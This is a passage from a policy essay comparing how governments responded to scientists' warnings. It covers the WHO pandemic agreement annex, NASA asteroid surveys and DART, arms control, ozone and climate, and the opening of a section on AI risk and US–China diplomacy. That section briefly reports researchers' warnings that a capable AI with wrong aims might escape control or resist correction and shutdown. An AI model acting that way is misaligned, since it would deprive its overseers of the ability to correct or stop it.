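The agreement is meant to improve surveillance, coordination and access to vaccines. Under its central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They missed the May 2026 deadline, and countries cannot start ratifying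 the agreement until the annex is complete, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026).

The dispute goes back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Developing countries fear that once they hand over a pathogen, they will have nothing left to bargain with. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, explains that the African countries have therefore proposed keeping samples and data under national or regional control and requiring manufacturers to sign a contract to share benefits before they get access. Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan answers that countries will share quickly only "when they can see what comes back". Much of the argument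 is about who has to go first, as it was with the plans for atomic control in 1946.

Smaller questions also remain unresolved. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates at the eighth round of talks, in September 2026, could not agree on what counts as a pathogen "with pandemic potential" or on the role of laboratories and databases.

The United States formally left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In its fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the US Department of Health and Human Services blames the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and its lack of independence. President Trump had first tried to leave in 2020, but President Biden reversed the decision. The United States had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions.

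China has replaced only a little of this money. It is now the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary contributions remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised an extra $500 million over five years, which would be $100 million a year, about 15 percent of what the Americans used to pay. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that 17 months later nobody could find a record of any payment. The WHO has cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion.

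The American government has also opposed agreements that would require little of it. In July 2025 it rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3; the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that the American representative objected to "divisive ideologies" and to the text's references to the annex.

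The same day, the WHO announced a plan to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours. The plan would help with diseases that nobody has noticed, but doctors in Wuhan had noticed the disease and officials kept it quiet. The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November without a final text. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Until they do, the agreement remains at step 1 on the scale.

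## Asteroid detection

Asteroid impacts large enough to threaten civilisation are much rarer than pandemics but easier to predict. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path for decades ahead. In 1990, the US Congress began pressing NASA to look for dangerous asteroids, and astronomers have since found nearly all of the largest ones.

### From the dinosaurs to Congress

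In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued in *Science* that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay at Gubbio, Italy, rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The warning about future impacts came from a NASA workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, where scientists and engineers concluded that much smaller and more frequent impacts could threaten civilisation.

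Hardly anyone heard about the workshop. Its participants drafted a 90-page report, but their chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, never finished it. Chapman, who attended, thinks Shoemaker had simply taken on too much (*History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, 1998). In 1989 Chapman and the NASA scientist David Morrison described the workshop's conclusions in a book, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members. A professional society of aerospace engineers also lobbied Congress. In September 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them.

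In 1992 Morrison's committee published the Spaceguard report, which proposed six new telescopes to find 90 percent of the threatening asteroids over one kilometre wide within 25 years. The telescopes would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. NASA's head of planetary exploration thought the search would compete with the basic research he preferred. In 1993 NASA provided less than $500,000 in extra money for searches.

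In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which anybody with a small telescope could see. Before the last fragment had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the largest objects within ten years. Shoemaker's committee produced a cheaper plan, at about $60 million. NASA sent it to Congress in 1995 but recommended against starting, because of budget pressure.

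Interest revived in March 1998, when an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. His colleagues ruled this out within a day. At a House hearing that May, Chapman (1998) testified in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* that astronomers had found only 12 percent of an estimated 2,000 asteroids over one kilometre wide. At the rate of discovery at the time, finding 90 percent would take nearly a century. Members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the problem.

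Before the hearing, NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90 percent within ten years, but the goal had no funding. After the hearing, NASA promised to roughly double its spending on searches and opened an office to run them. Scientists had brought the problem to Congress years before the comet, the false alarm or the two asteroid films of summer 1998. Those events probably explain why NASA finally acted that year, but without the earlier warning Congress would have had no plan to revive.

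### Three thousand deaths a year

Supporters of a survey had to justify spending money on a disaster that nobody had ever seen. They did it with an average. A common estimate in the 1990s was that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe occurred about once in 500,000 years and would kill about 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity. Most would starve, because dust would dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. The average is therefore

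1,500,000,000 deaths ÷ 500,000 years = 3,000 deaths a year.

In almost every year, asteroid impacts kill no one. Chapman told Congress that an American's lifetime chance of dying from an impact was about 1 in 20,000, the same as the chance of dying in an airliner crash.

On these figures, the survey was a bargain even for a country that paid for it alone. Americans made up about 4.5 percent of the world's population, so about 135 of the 3,000 deaths would be American. If finding an asteroid in time meant that people could avoid the disaster, finding 90 percent of them would save about 120 American lives in an average year. Shoemaker's plan cost about $4 million a year over 15 years, or about $33,000 for each American life saved.

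The inputs to the average were rough. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* later put the interval between impacts of one-kilometre asteroids at about a million years, which would halve the average. According to the report, most estimates also put the threshold for a global catastrophe higher, at 1.5 to 2 kilometres.

Surveys have since reduced the estimate much further. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids over one kilometre wide and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so the total is less than half what astronomers thought in 1998. None of the known ones is a current threat, according to Spacewatch (2026), a University of Arizona survey. If 2,000 unknown asteroids accounted for 3,000 deaths a year, 50 would account for 75. That figure excludes comets from the outer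 solar system, which are much harder to spot in advance.

The searches lowered the estimated risk of an impact by replacing an average with knowledge about particular objects. None of the 874 asteroids was on course for the Earth. If one had been, the estimate would have risen enormously, but people would have had time to respond.

### The goal that Congress did not pay for

NASA reached the one-kilometre goal at the end of 2010, about two years late, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. The effort was cheap because NASA mostly refurbished old telescopes instead of building new ones. The most productive early project, LINEAR, used technology that the US Air Force had developed for watching satellites. Even so, funding was insecure. Congress provided $1.6 million for 1999 and then dropped the item, so NASA had to take funds from other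 programmes.

In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region but probably not the whole world. It reflects only about a fiftieth as much sunlight as an equally dark one a kilometre wide, so the search needed better telescopes. But the National Research Council found that the White House had not requested new funds for the search and Congress had not provided any. In practice the mandate was little more than a statement, which is step 1 on the scale.

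| | Over 1 km | Over 140 m |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set | 1998 | 2005 |
| Deadline for finding 90% | 2008 | 2020 |
| Found by August 2025 | 874 | 11,373 |
| Estimated number left | 50 | 14,000 |
| Share found | 95% | 45% |

Surveys had found only 24 percent of 140-metre asteroids by 2014. Spending had risen to more than $20 million a year after 2010, according to The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense*, but ground-based telescopes were still finding only about 500 of these asteroids a year when NASA admitted that it would probably miss the deadline. At that rate, reaching 90 percent would take until about 2048.

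NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat. The Space Review reports that it will cost $1.2 billion and launch no later than June 2028. In October NASA (2026) reported that the telescope's sunshade was ready. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the telescope should reach the goal after 10 to 12 years of operation, almost 20 years after the deadline.

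The difference in cost probably explains most of the difference in results. The one-kilometre survey addressed the greater danger and could use existing equipment, while the 140-metre survey needed a large new investment to remove a smaller risk.

### Chelyabinsk and 2024 YR4

In February 2013 an asteroid 15 to 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured more than 1,000 people, many of them through broken window glass. No one had detected the asteroid beforehand, and it was far too small to be covered by either of NASA's search goals. NASA nevertheless asked for $40.5 million for the search in its next budget, nearly twice as much as before, and Congress agreed to the increase for one year.

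That October the UN General Assembly backed an International Asteroid Warning Network, which shares observations and issues warnings, and a Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies work out how they might deflect an asteroid. The American, Russian and Chinese space agencies all belong to the planning group, which can recommend a mission but cannot order one.

The warning network's first serious case was the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. By February 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had risen to about 3 percent, but within days the estimate fell to almost zero.

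The estimated odds of an asteroid impact tend to rise before they fall, even when the asteroid is going to miss. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which the asteroid could be on the day it passes. Suppose the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long and runs across the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide. The chance of an impact is then about 1 percent. Better observations might shorten the strip to 425,000 kilometres with the Earth still inside it, and the chance would triple to 3 percent. If further observations leave the Earth outside the strip, the chance drops to zero.

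In the false alarm of 1998, astronomers could have ruled out an impact by checking data they already had. In 2025, by contrast, they followed an agreed procedure and published the odds as they changed. NASA later credited international coordination with "retiring" the risk. The public may still remember both cases as false alarms, which could make the next warning less credible.

### Pushing an asteroid

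A small push is enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if it comes early. Changing the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second would move it about 3,000 kilometres in ten years if it simply drifted. But a push along its direction of travel also changes the time it takes to orbit the Sun, which roughly triples the distance to 9,000 kilometres, more than the Earth's radius.

NASA tested the method in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Astronomers could measure the effect from the ground by timing the dips in brightness as one asteroid passed in front of the other. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of almost 12 hours by about 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The crash also slightly changed the pair's path around the Sun,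 according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026).

A European spacecraft, Hera, reached the pair in November 2026. Its first images show a stadium-sized crater across one face of Dimorphos, while other areas look unchanged, according to the *Newsletter December 2026* of ESA's NEO Coordination Centre (2026). DART was only a test, and in February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported space officials' warning that there was currently no way to deflect a threatening asteroid.

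China is planning its own test. *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* (Xin, 2026) reports that a spacecraft would hit an asteroid at more than 9 kilometres per second in 2029 or 2030, compared with 6.1 for DART. The likely target, 2015 XF261, is only about 30 metres wide, so it has less than a hundredth of Dimorphos's volume and might break apart. A second spacecraft would arrive months earlier to study the asteroid and then observe the impact. *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) adds that the project is still a feasibility study and the target could change.

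### Why rivals could cooperate

A catalogue of asteroids protects every country and gives none of them an advantage over the others. The United States therefore did not need a promise from Russia or China before it started looking, and it lost nothing by publishing what it found. Although the survey is a study, it is closer to a protective measure, because finding an asteroid early is most of the protection.

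The United States paid for much of this work, and other countries benefited. In 2009 it was the only country with an operating survey. According to Landis and colleagues, NASA-funded projects have made more than 98 percent of all discoveries. Other countries helped with follow-up observations. Russia showed strong interest, partly because the largest impact in recorded history flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908, but it had little money in the 1990s. The survey therefore shows that a great power will act on a warning when acting is cheap and safe, but it is weak evidence that rivals can restrain themselves.

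### The deflection dilemma

Deflection is harder to share than detection because it can also be a weapon. In 1994 Carl Sagan, who had helped publicise nuclear winter, and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro argued that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so someone who wanted to cause an impact would have many to choose from.

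If a catastrophic impact occurs naturally once in 500,000 years, a permanent deflection system would do more harm than good if the yearly chance of somebody using it to cause one exceeded 1 in 500,000. Nobody could promise odds that low for any weapon. The survey has strengthened the case against a permanent system, because the natural risk from large asteroids is now much smaller while the risk of misuse has not fallen in the same way.

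An asteroid would be a poor weapon for most governments. It would take years to arrive, while nuclear missiles can do terrible damage within an hour. Astronomers everywhere could watch it coming, and another country might push it back. Sagan, however, worried about a "madman", who might not care about these drawbacks. He even wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all, in case finding one provoked a dangerous military response. That goes too far, since a good catalogue gives governments a reason not to build a deflection system until they need one.

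The American weapons laboratories wanted to start sooner. In early 1992 Los Alamos hosted a NASA workshop on deflection, where Edward Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood were leading participants. Many of the proposals adapted SDI technology to shoot at very small asteroids, which Chapman and other astronomers said would burn up harmlessly. The Chelyabinsk explosion has since shown that an asteroid of 15 to 20 metres can hurt people. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb.

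The organisers kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Many people concluded that weapons designers were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. The controversy also hurt the astronomers by giving NASA another reason to avoid the subject.

The laboratories had a technical case, because a nuclear explosion may be the only thing powerful enough to stop a very large asteroid or one discovered only a few years before impact. But the 1963 test ban prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and rivals would have to trust that the bomb was really meant for an asteroid. Chapman notes that in 1996 Chinese officials cited the possible use of nuclear weapons against asteroids as a reason to oppose a complete test ban. China still signed the treaty that September.

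## What separated the warnings that worked from those that did not

Most of the warnings led governments to do something, but few led rivals to restrain themselves. The table gives the highest step each rival reached on the five-step scale, how strongly the evidence suggests the warning was the cause, and the conditions at the time. All the entries are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with many of them. Failed offers, such as the American plan of 1946, count only as statements.

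| Warning | Highest step | Evidence that the warning caused it | Credibility | Channel | Timing | Cost of restraint or action | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic arms race, 1944–46 | US 1, USSR 1 | Strong for the American plan, weak for the Soviet one | High, except on how soon Moscow would have a bomb | Leaders and their advisers | Early, but with no agreed plan | Very high | Very intrusive |
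| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–56 | US none, USSR 1 | Weak | High on the danger, divided on policy | Official advisers | Poor; just after the first Soviet test | Very high | Tests detectable from outside |
| Fallout, 1954–63 | US 4, USSR 4 | Fairly strong for the US, weak for the USSR | Moderate; small doses in dispute | Press, petitions, UN | Good after the Cuban crisis | Low | Easy from outside |
| Missile defence, 1964–72 | US 4, USSR 4 | Moderate | High in the US, slow to grow in Moscow | Private talks, officials | Good; few defences built | Low | Fairly easy by satellite |
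| SDI, 1983–87 | US 4, USSR 4 | Moderate for the USSR, weak for the US | High | Gorbachev's advisers | Good; a new Soviet leader | Moderate | Inspectors on site |
| Nuclear winter, from 1982 | US 2, USSR 2 | Strong for research, weak for arms cuts | Disputed | Press, Congress, Gorbachev's advisers | Poor; no acceptable remedy | Very high | Possible for missiles, not for targets |
| Ozone loss, from 1974 | US 4, USSR 4, China 4 | Strong | Moderate until 1988, then high | Joint assessments, agencies, industry | Good; substitutes close | Low | Air samples, with gaps |
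| Climate change, from the 1980s | US 3, China 3 | Moderate | High | UN panel, press, agencies | Poor at first; clean energy expensive | High | Fair, but no penalties |
| Biological weapons, 1963–75 | US 3, USSR 1 | Fairly strong for the US | High in the US, low in Moscow | Nixon's advisers | Good in Washington | Low for the US | None |
| Pandemics, from 2003 | US 3, China 2 | Moderate | High, but without a date | Official bodies, exercises | Attention fades between outbreaks | Moderate, every year | Weak |
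| Asteroids, from 1981 | US 3, Russia 2, China 2 | Strong | High | Congress | Good; telescopes available | Low | Not needed |

In every case that reached step 4, restraint required each side to give up at most a moderate amount. Neither side got past step 2 when restraint would have required giving up a great deal, as with the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. No warning clearly took a great power to step 5. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests came closest, but he could have ended it at any time.

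### Comparing the conditions in pairs

No two real cases differ in only one condition, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of each one, but some comparisons are still useful.

The ozone and climate cases suggest that governments can act on a warning without proof and may fail to act even when they have it. According to Benedick, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the models predicted no global loss of ozone for at least twenty years at existing emissions. The science had become less certain in the early 1980s. Dialogue Earth reports that "no-regrets" policies, which made sense however the science turned out, kept attention on what to do.

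In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out how carbon dioxide could warm the Earth. He later estimated that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would raise temperatures by 4°C (Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). Scientists now agree on the main points, but Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that total carbon dioxide emissions will rise to 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, even though emissions from fossil fuels should fall by 0.4 percent, partly because of the conflict with Iran.

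The United States is abandoning commitments it made when the evidence was weaker. It will leave the 1992 climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026). It has also revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* describes the finding as key to federal limits on emissions from vehicles, power plants and factories.

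Costs explain the difference between ozone and climate better than credibility does. On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent by acting alone to cut CFCs, so a president had reason to act even if the warning had only about a 1.5 percent chance of being right. On Nordhaus and Boyer's figures, Kyoto would have cost the country far more than it gained, so even certainty about the warning would not have made joining worthwhile. Both sets of figures are disputable, but more proof can change a decision only if it convinces leaders that acting is worthwhile, as the proof of March 1988 did for DuPont and European governments.

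It is less clear whether private warnings worked better than public ones. American scientists spent years privately explaining the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues, and a treaty followed. The TTAPS team announced nuclear winter at a televised conference and in a Sunday magazine, and its warning led to studies. But nuclear winter also reached Gorbachev privately, through Velikhov, and the two groups wanted very different things. The ABM Treaty required each side to give up a system that might not work, while getting below Sagan's threshold meant giving up at least 96 percent of all warheads.

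Meselson's two attempts to end the American germ weapons programme are a closer comparison. His 1967 petition and his private papers of 1969 and 1970 concerned the same weapons, but only the papers were followed by a change of policy. The president had also changed between the two attempts, so even this comparison is imperfect.

Public campaigns also have to stay in the news. Beard and Bronson quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell on why he helped found the Committee of 100, a British group that broke the law to protest against nuclear weapons. He wrote that the press was getting used to the ordinary campaign for disarmament and beginning to doubt its news value. Private advisers don't need press coverage, but they lose their influence when the leader they advise leaves office.

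Fallout is the best case for judging the effect of timing because so much else stayed the same. Khrushchev refused an atmospheric test ban in 1961 and 1962 but accepted one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and his quarrel with China. Scientists controlled neither event, but they had already helped prepare a proposal.

Credibility and access to leaders were not enough. The physicists of the 1940s had much more access than the asteroid researchers but less success. They wanted governments to give up the most powerful weapon in the world, while the asteroid researchers wanted a cheap survey that gave no country an advantage.

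Cost affects how governments respond to a warning even when they have no rival to worry about, as the slow search for smaller asteroids shows. Rival powers also need a way to check that the other side has stopped the dangerous activity.

Compliance with the test ban of 1963 was much easier to verify than compliance with the germ weapons convention of 1972. Each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside, and both kept the ban. Outsiders could not see inside Soviet germ laboratories, and the Soviet Union was expanding its germ weapons programme when it signed the convention.

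The two treaties also differed in how much reason they gave states to cheat. A state could go on developing nuclear weapons through underground tests, so it had little reason to break the test ban, but the germ weapons convention left the Soviet programme no legal way to continue. Negotiators can sometimes make a treaty easier to verify by limiting what it covers, as they did by leaving out underground tests, but this leaves part of the problem unsolved.

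### Do states act only on their interests?

Sceptics argue that states follow their interests and use science only to justify what they would have done anyway. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) applies a simple version of this argument to environmental treaties. It classifies countries by how much a problem would harm them and how much it would cost them to reduce it. Countries that would suffer badly and can reduce the problem cheaply push for strict rules, those in the opposite position resist them, and the rest fall in between.

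Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory worked well for ozone, but for acid rain it explained only the countries that pushed for action. They cite a study in which Rowlands applied the theory to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. This is rather weak support, because Rowlands distinguished three kinds of response, so random guessing would have got about eight right.

Sunstein applies similar reasoning to the United States and concludes that complying with Kyoto might have been a bad deal for the country even if its compliance had guaranteed everyone else's. A conditional agreement solves the problem of the two navies because each gains when both stop, but it cannot help a state that would lose, or believes it would lose, even if everyone complied.

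In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, a guest post on a climate policy blog, Grundmann (2012) disputes that cost-benefit analysis was decisive in the ozone treaty. In his account, a coalition of atmospheric scientists, American agencies, diplomats and the UN's environment programme won despite White House resistance, partly through luck. For example, American producers wanted the same rules for their European competitors, and the Greens had entered the German parliament.

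Twelve years after Grundmann wrote this, the National Security Archive published a memo in which Reagan's economists found that the benefits of the first cuts were about 100 times the costs. The memo weakens his objection, since officials had it before Reagan decided. But the State Department and the EPA had already been seeking deep cuts for months, so the analysis probably helped settle the argument in the cabinet rather than start it.

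Haas gives the sceptics a more basic reply. He accepts that power and domestic politics constrain governments, but argues that on technical questions governments often do not know what their interests are. Officials then turn to experts, who may tell them what those interests are or give them the facts to work it out. For example, in 1973 no government saw a reason to limit CFCs, although they were already drifting into the stratosphere. By the late 1980s the American government estimated the benefits of controlling them at trillions of dollars. Its interest had changed mainly because people had learned what CFCs could do.

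Sprinz and Vaahtoranta concede much of this. They write that a scientifically informed perception of risk can make leaders act, and cite West Germany, which changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. Their theory explains what a state does once it knows the harm and the cost, and scientists supply much of that knowledge.

"Interest" can also be defined so loosely that it explains any decision. Scientific American reports that the American decision to leave the 1992 climate convention came from an order to find treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States". Earlier presidents had thought the same treaty served those interests. To test the theory, researchers have to measure a state's interests before they know what it did, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta at least try to do.

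Each view fits some of the cases. Governments had no settled opinion on CFCs or asteroids, so scientists could help define the national interest. Governments did have strong opinions on nuclear weapons, and officials mostly interpreted new findings to fit those opinions, as Weinberger and his critics both did with nuclear winter. Haas describes a similar limit in John Ikenberry's work on the economic settlement after the Second World War, where experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. Germ weapons are a partial exception, because scientists helped persuade an American president that the country did not need the ones it already had.

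### Do warning shots produce agreements?

Many people, including some who worry about AI, expect governments to agree on serious measures only after a warning shot. Two nuclear accidents show why this is plausible but too simple.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, but very little radiation escaped. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to have governments prepare a convention on nuclear safety and mutual help after accidents. Because a treaty would take time to negotiate, the agency first issued voluntary guidelines, in 1984 and 1985.

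On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two binding conventions. One requires states to warn other countries that an accident might affect, and the other requires states to cooperate in providing help. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) calls the speed unprecedented. The convention on warnings took effect in October.

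Chernobyl was a larger accident than Three Mile Island, and its fallout crossed borders, which gave other governments a direct interest in the response. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, but diplomats could build on the guidelines drawn up after it, which helped make a quick treaty possible after Chernobyl.

The conventions also required very little. States with nuclear weapons would not accept international rules for their armed forces, so reporting an accident with a weapon or a weapons test is optional. India's representative complained about this when signing. The quick treaties addressed governments' silence after an accident but did little to prevent another one. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. In a 1989 article reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, the lawyer Berthold Moser noted that 17 or 18 reactors of the Chernobyl type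 were still operating in the Soviet Union.

Other shocks have had very uneven results, and the severity of a disaster is a poor guide by itself. Governments agreed on the test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis but nine years after the Bravo test. SARS led to new health regulations in about two years, while COVID-19 has not yet produced a working agreement after nearly seven. The explosion over Chelyabinsk got NASA one year of extra money. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a non-binding plan. A disaster seems to help most when somebody has already prepared a fairly cheap measure and each government expects to benefit from it.

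### When warnings help to justify weapons

A warning can make governments more interested in the thing scientists fear. In 1939, as Beard and Bronson recount, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt in a letter that a single nuclear bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. They feared that Germany would build one first, and their letter helped start the American research that led to the Manhattan Project. In 1945, Szilard petitioned Truman over the use of the bomb.

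Later warnings faced the same difficulty, even though they asked for restraint and the letter had not. Anyone who warns that a weapon could destroy civilisation also shows how powerful it is, and a government that distrusts its rival may conclude that it has to get the weapon first. Truman reasoned this way about the hydrogen bomb.

Warnings can also give people new arguments for projects they already support. Weinberger used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence and for accurate missiles with smaller warheads. Edward Teller and others at the weapons laboratories responded to the asteroid warning with plans for nuclear explosions in space. Neither warning started these programmes or clearly made them larger, so the damage was probably modest. Germ weapons are a more worrying example, because Soviet weapons scientists learned from the books of Theodor Rosebury, who campaigned against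 germ warfare.

Scientists seem to run less risk of this when they can argue that a weapon is useless, as they did about missile defence and about germ weapons for a nuclear power. A leader who accepts such an argument can give up the weapon without worrying much about the rival. The argument doesn't always succeed, since the Soviet Union had as little need for germ weapons as the United States and built them anyway. And once scientists knew how to build the hydrogen bomb, they could not honestly have said that it would not work.

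### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of credibility, channel, timing, sacrifice and verification. Even if each condition is rated only good or bad, there are 32 combinations. Restraint that required little sacrifice was often easy to verify as well, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The cases are also not independent, because Teller, Sagan and Velikhov each appear in several, and people in later cases had learned from earlier ones.

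Hindsight also affects the table, because restraint looks cheap once states have accepted it and managed well. Benedick recalls that during the ozone negotiations, European, Japanese and Soviet officials maintained that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, would not work or cost too much. Grundmann writes that substitutes soon appeared and that countries beat their first targets within years. Someone filling in the table in 1986 might well have rated the cost as high.

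Famous warnings are a biased sample of all warnings. Suppose scientists gave 100 warnings and governments acted on 20. If historians remember 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 80, governments will seem to have acted on 60 percent of warnings rather than 20 percent. Few people now remember that in the late 1940s William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* linked the possible collapse of civilisation to soil erosion and pollution. The bias can also run the other way, because ignored warnings become famous after a disaster such as COVID-19.

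Research on experts has not corrected for this. Cross found that, with a few recent exceptions, researchers study one network at a time. Participants or their institutions also wrote some of the best-known accounts. Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash conferences with "vital background work" on three arms treaties, including the test ban. Some historians give the conferences less credit. Bronson was then running the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the same movement had founded.

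Success is hardest to identify when nothing happened. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, although by some estimates as many as 56 could have started a programme. Beard and Bronson take this as evidence that policy reduced the danger, but Kennedy's forecast may have been too high. They also cite a 2013 study that put the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61 percent, but caution that the true odds may never be known. If that estimate is even roughly right, the world avoided nuclear war partly by luck, and some of the policies that now look successful may have contributed little.

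## AI risk warnings and the United States and China

Since 2023, many leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could escape human control or give small groups the means to cause mass harm, for example by helping them make a dangerous virus. Loss of control could occur because developers train AI systems instead of writing out every rule, so they cannot be sure how a system will behave in situations its training did not cover. A very capable system that pursued the wrong aims might also resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.

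The best-known version of the warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several Chinese scientists.

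That November, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Like the ozone assessments, it brings together scientists from many countries to review the evidence. The editions of January 2025 and February 2026 reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The United States declined to endorse the second edition. Also in February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, though the vote committed it to very little.

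In September 2026 the companies themselves called for slower development. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, scaled back his company's development. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic estimated a 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years. On 23 September, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Under his proposal, governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system.

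### First steps under Biden

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the government. The order came five months after the extinction statement, and Biden had met AI researchers in between, so the warning could have influenced it. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to Biden's concerns. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

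China introduced its own AI rules in August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering certain chatbots to the public. The rules are largely about controlling political content, so warnings of catastrophe probably had little influence on them.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first agreement between the two countries' leaders on any limit to military AI. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, and neither leader proposed a way to check the other's command systems. The statement was therefore step 1 on the scale, but it was useful because it gave later negotiators a principle to extend.

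### The incident channel and the dialogue

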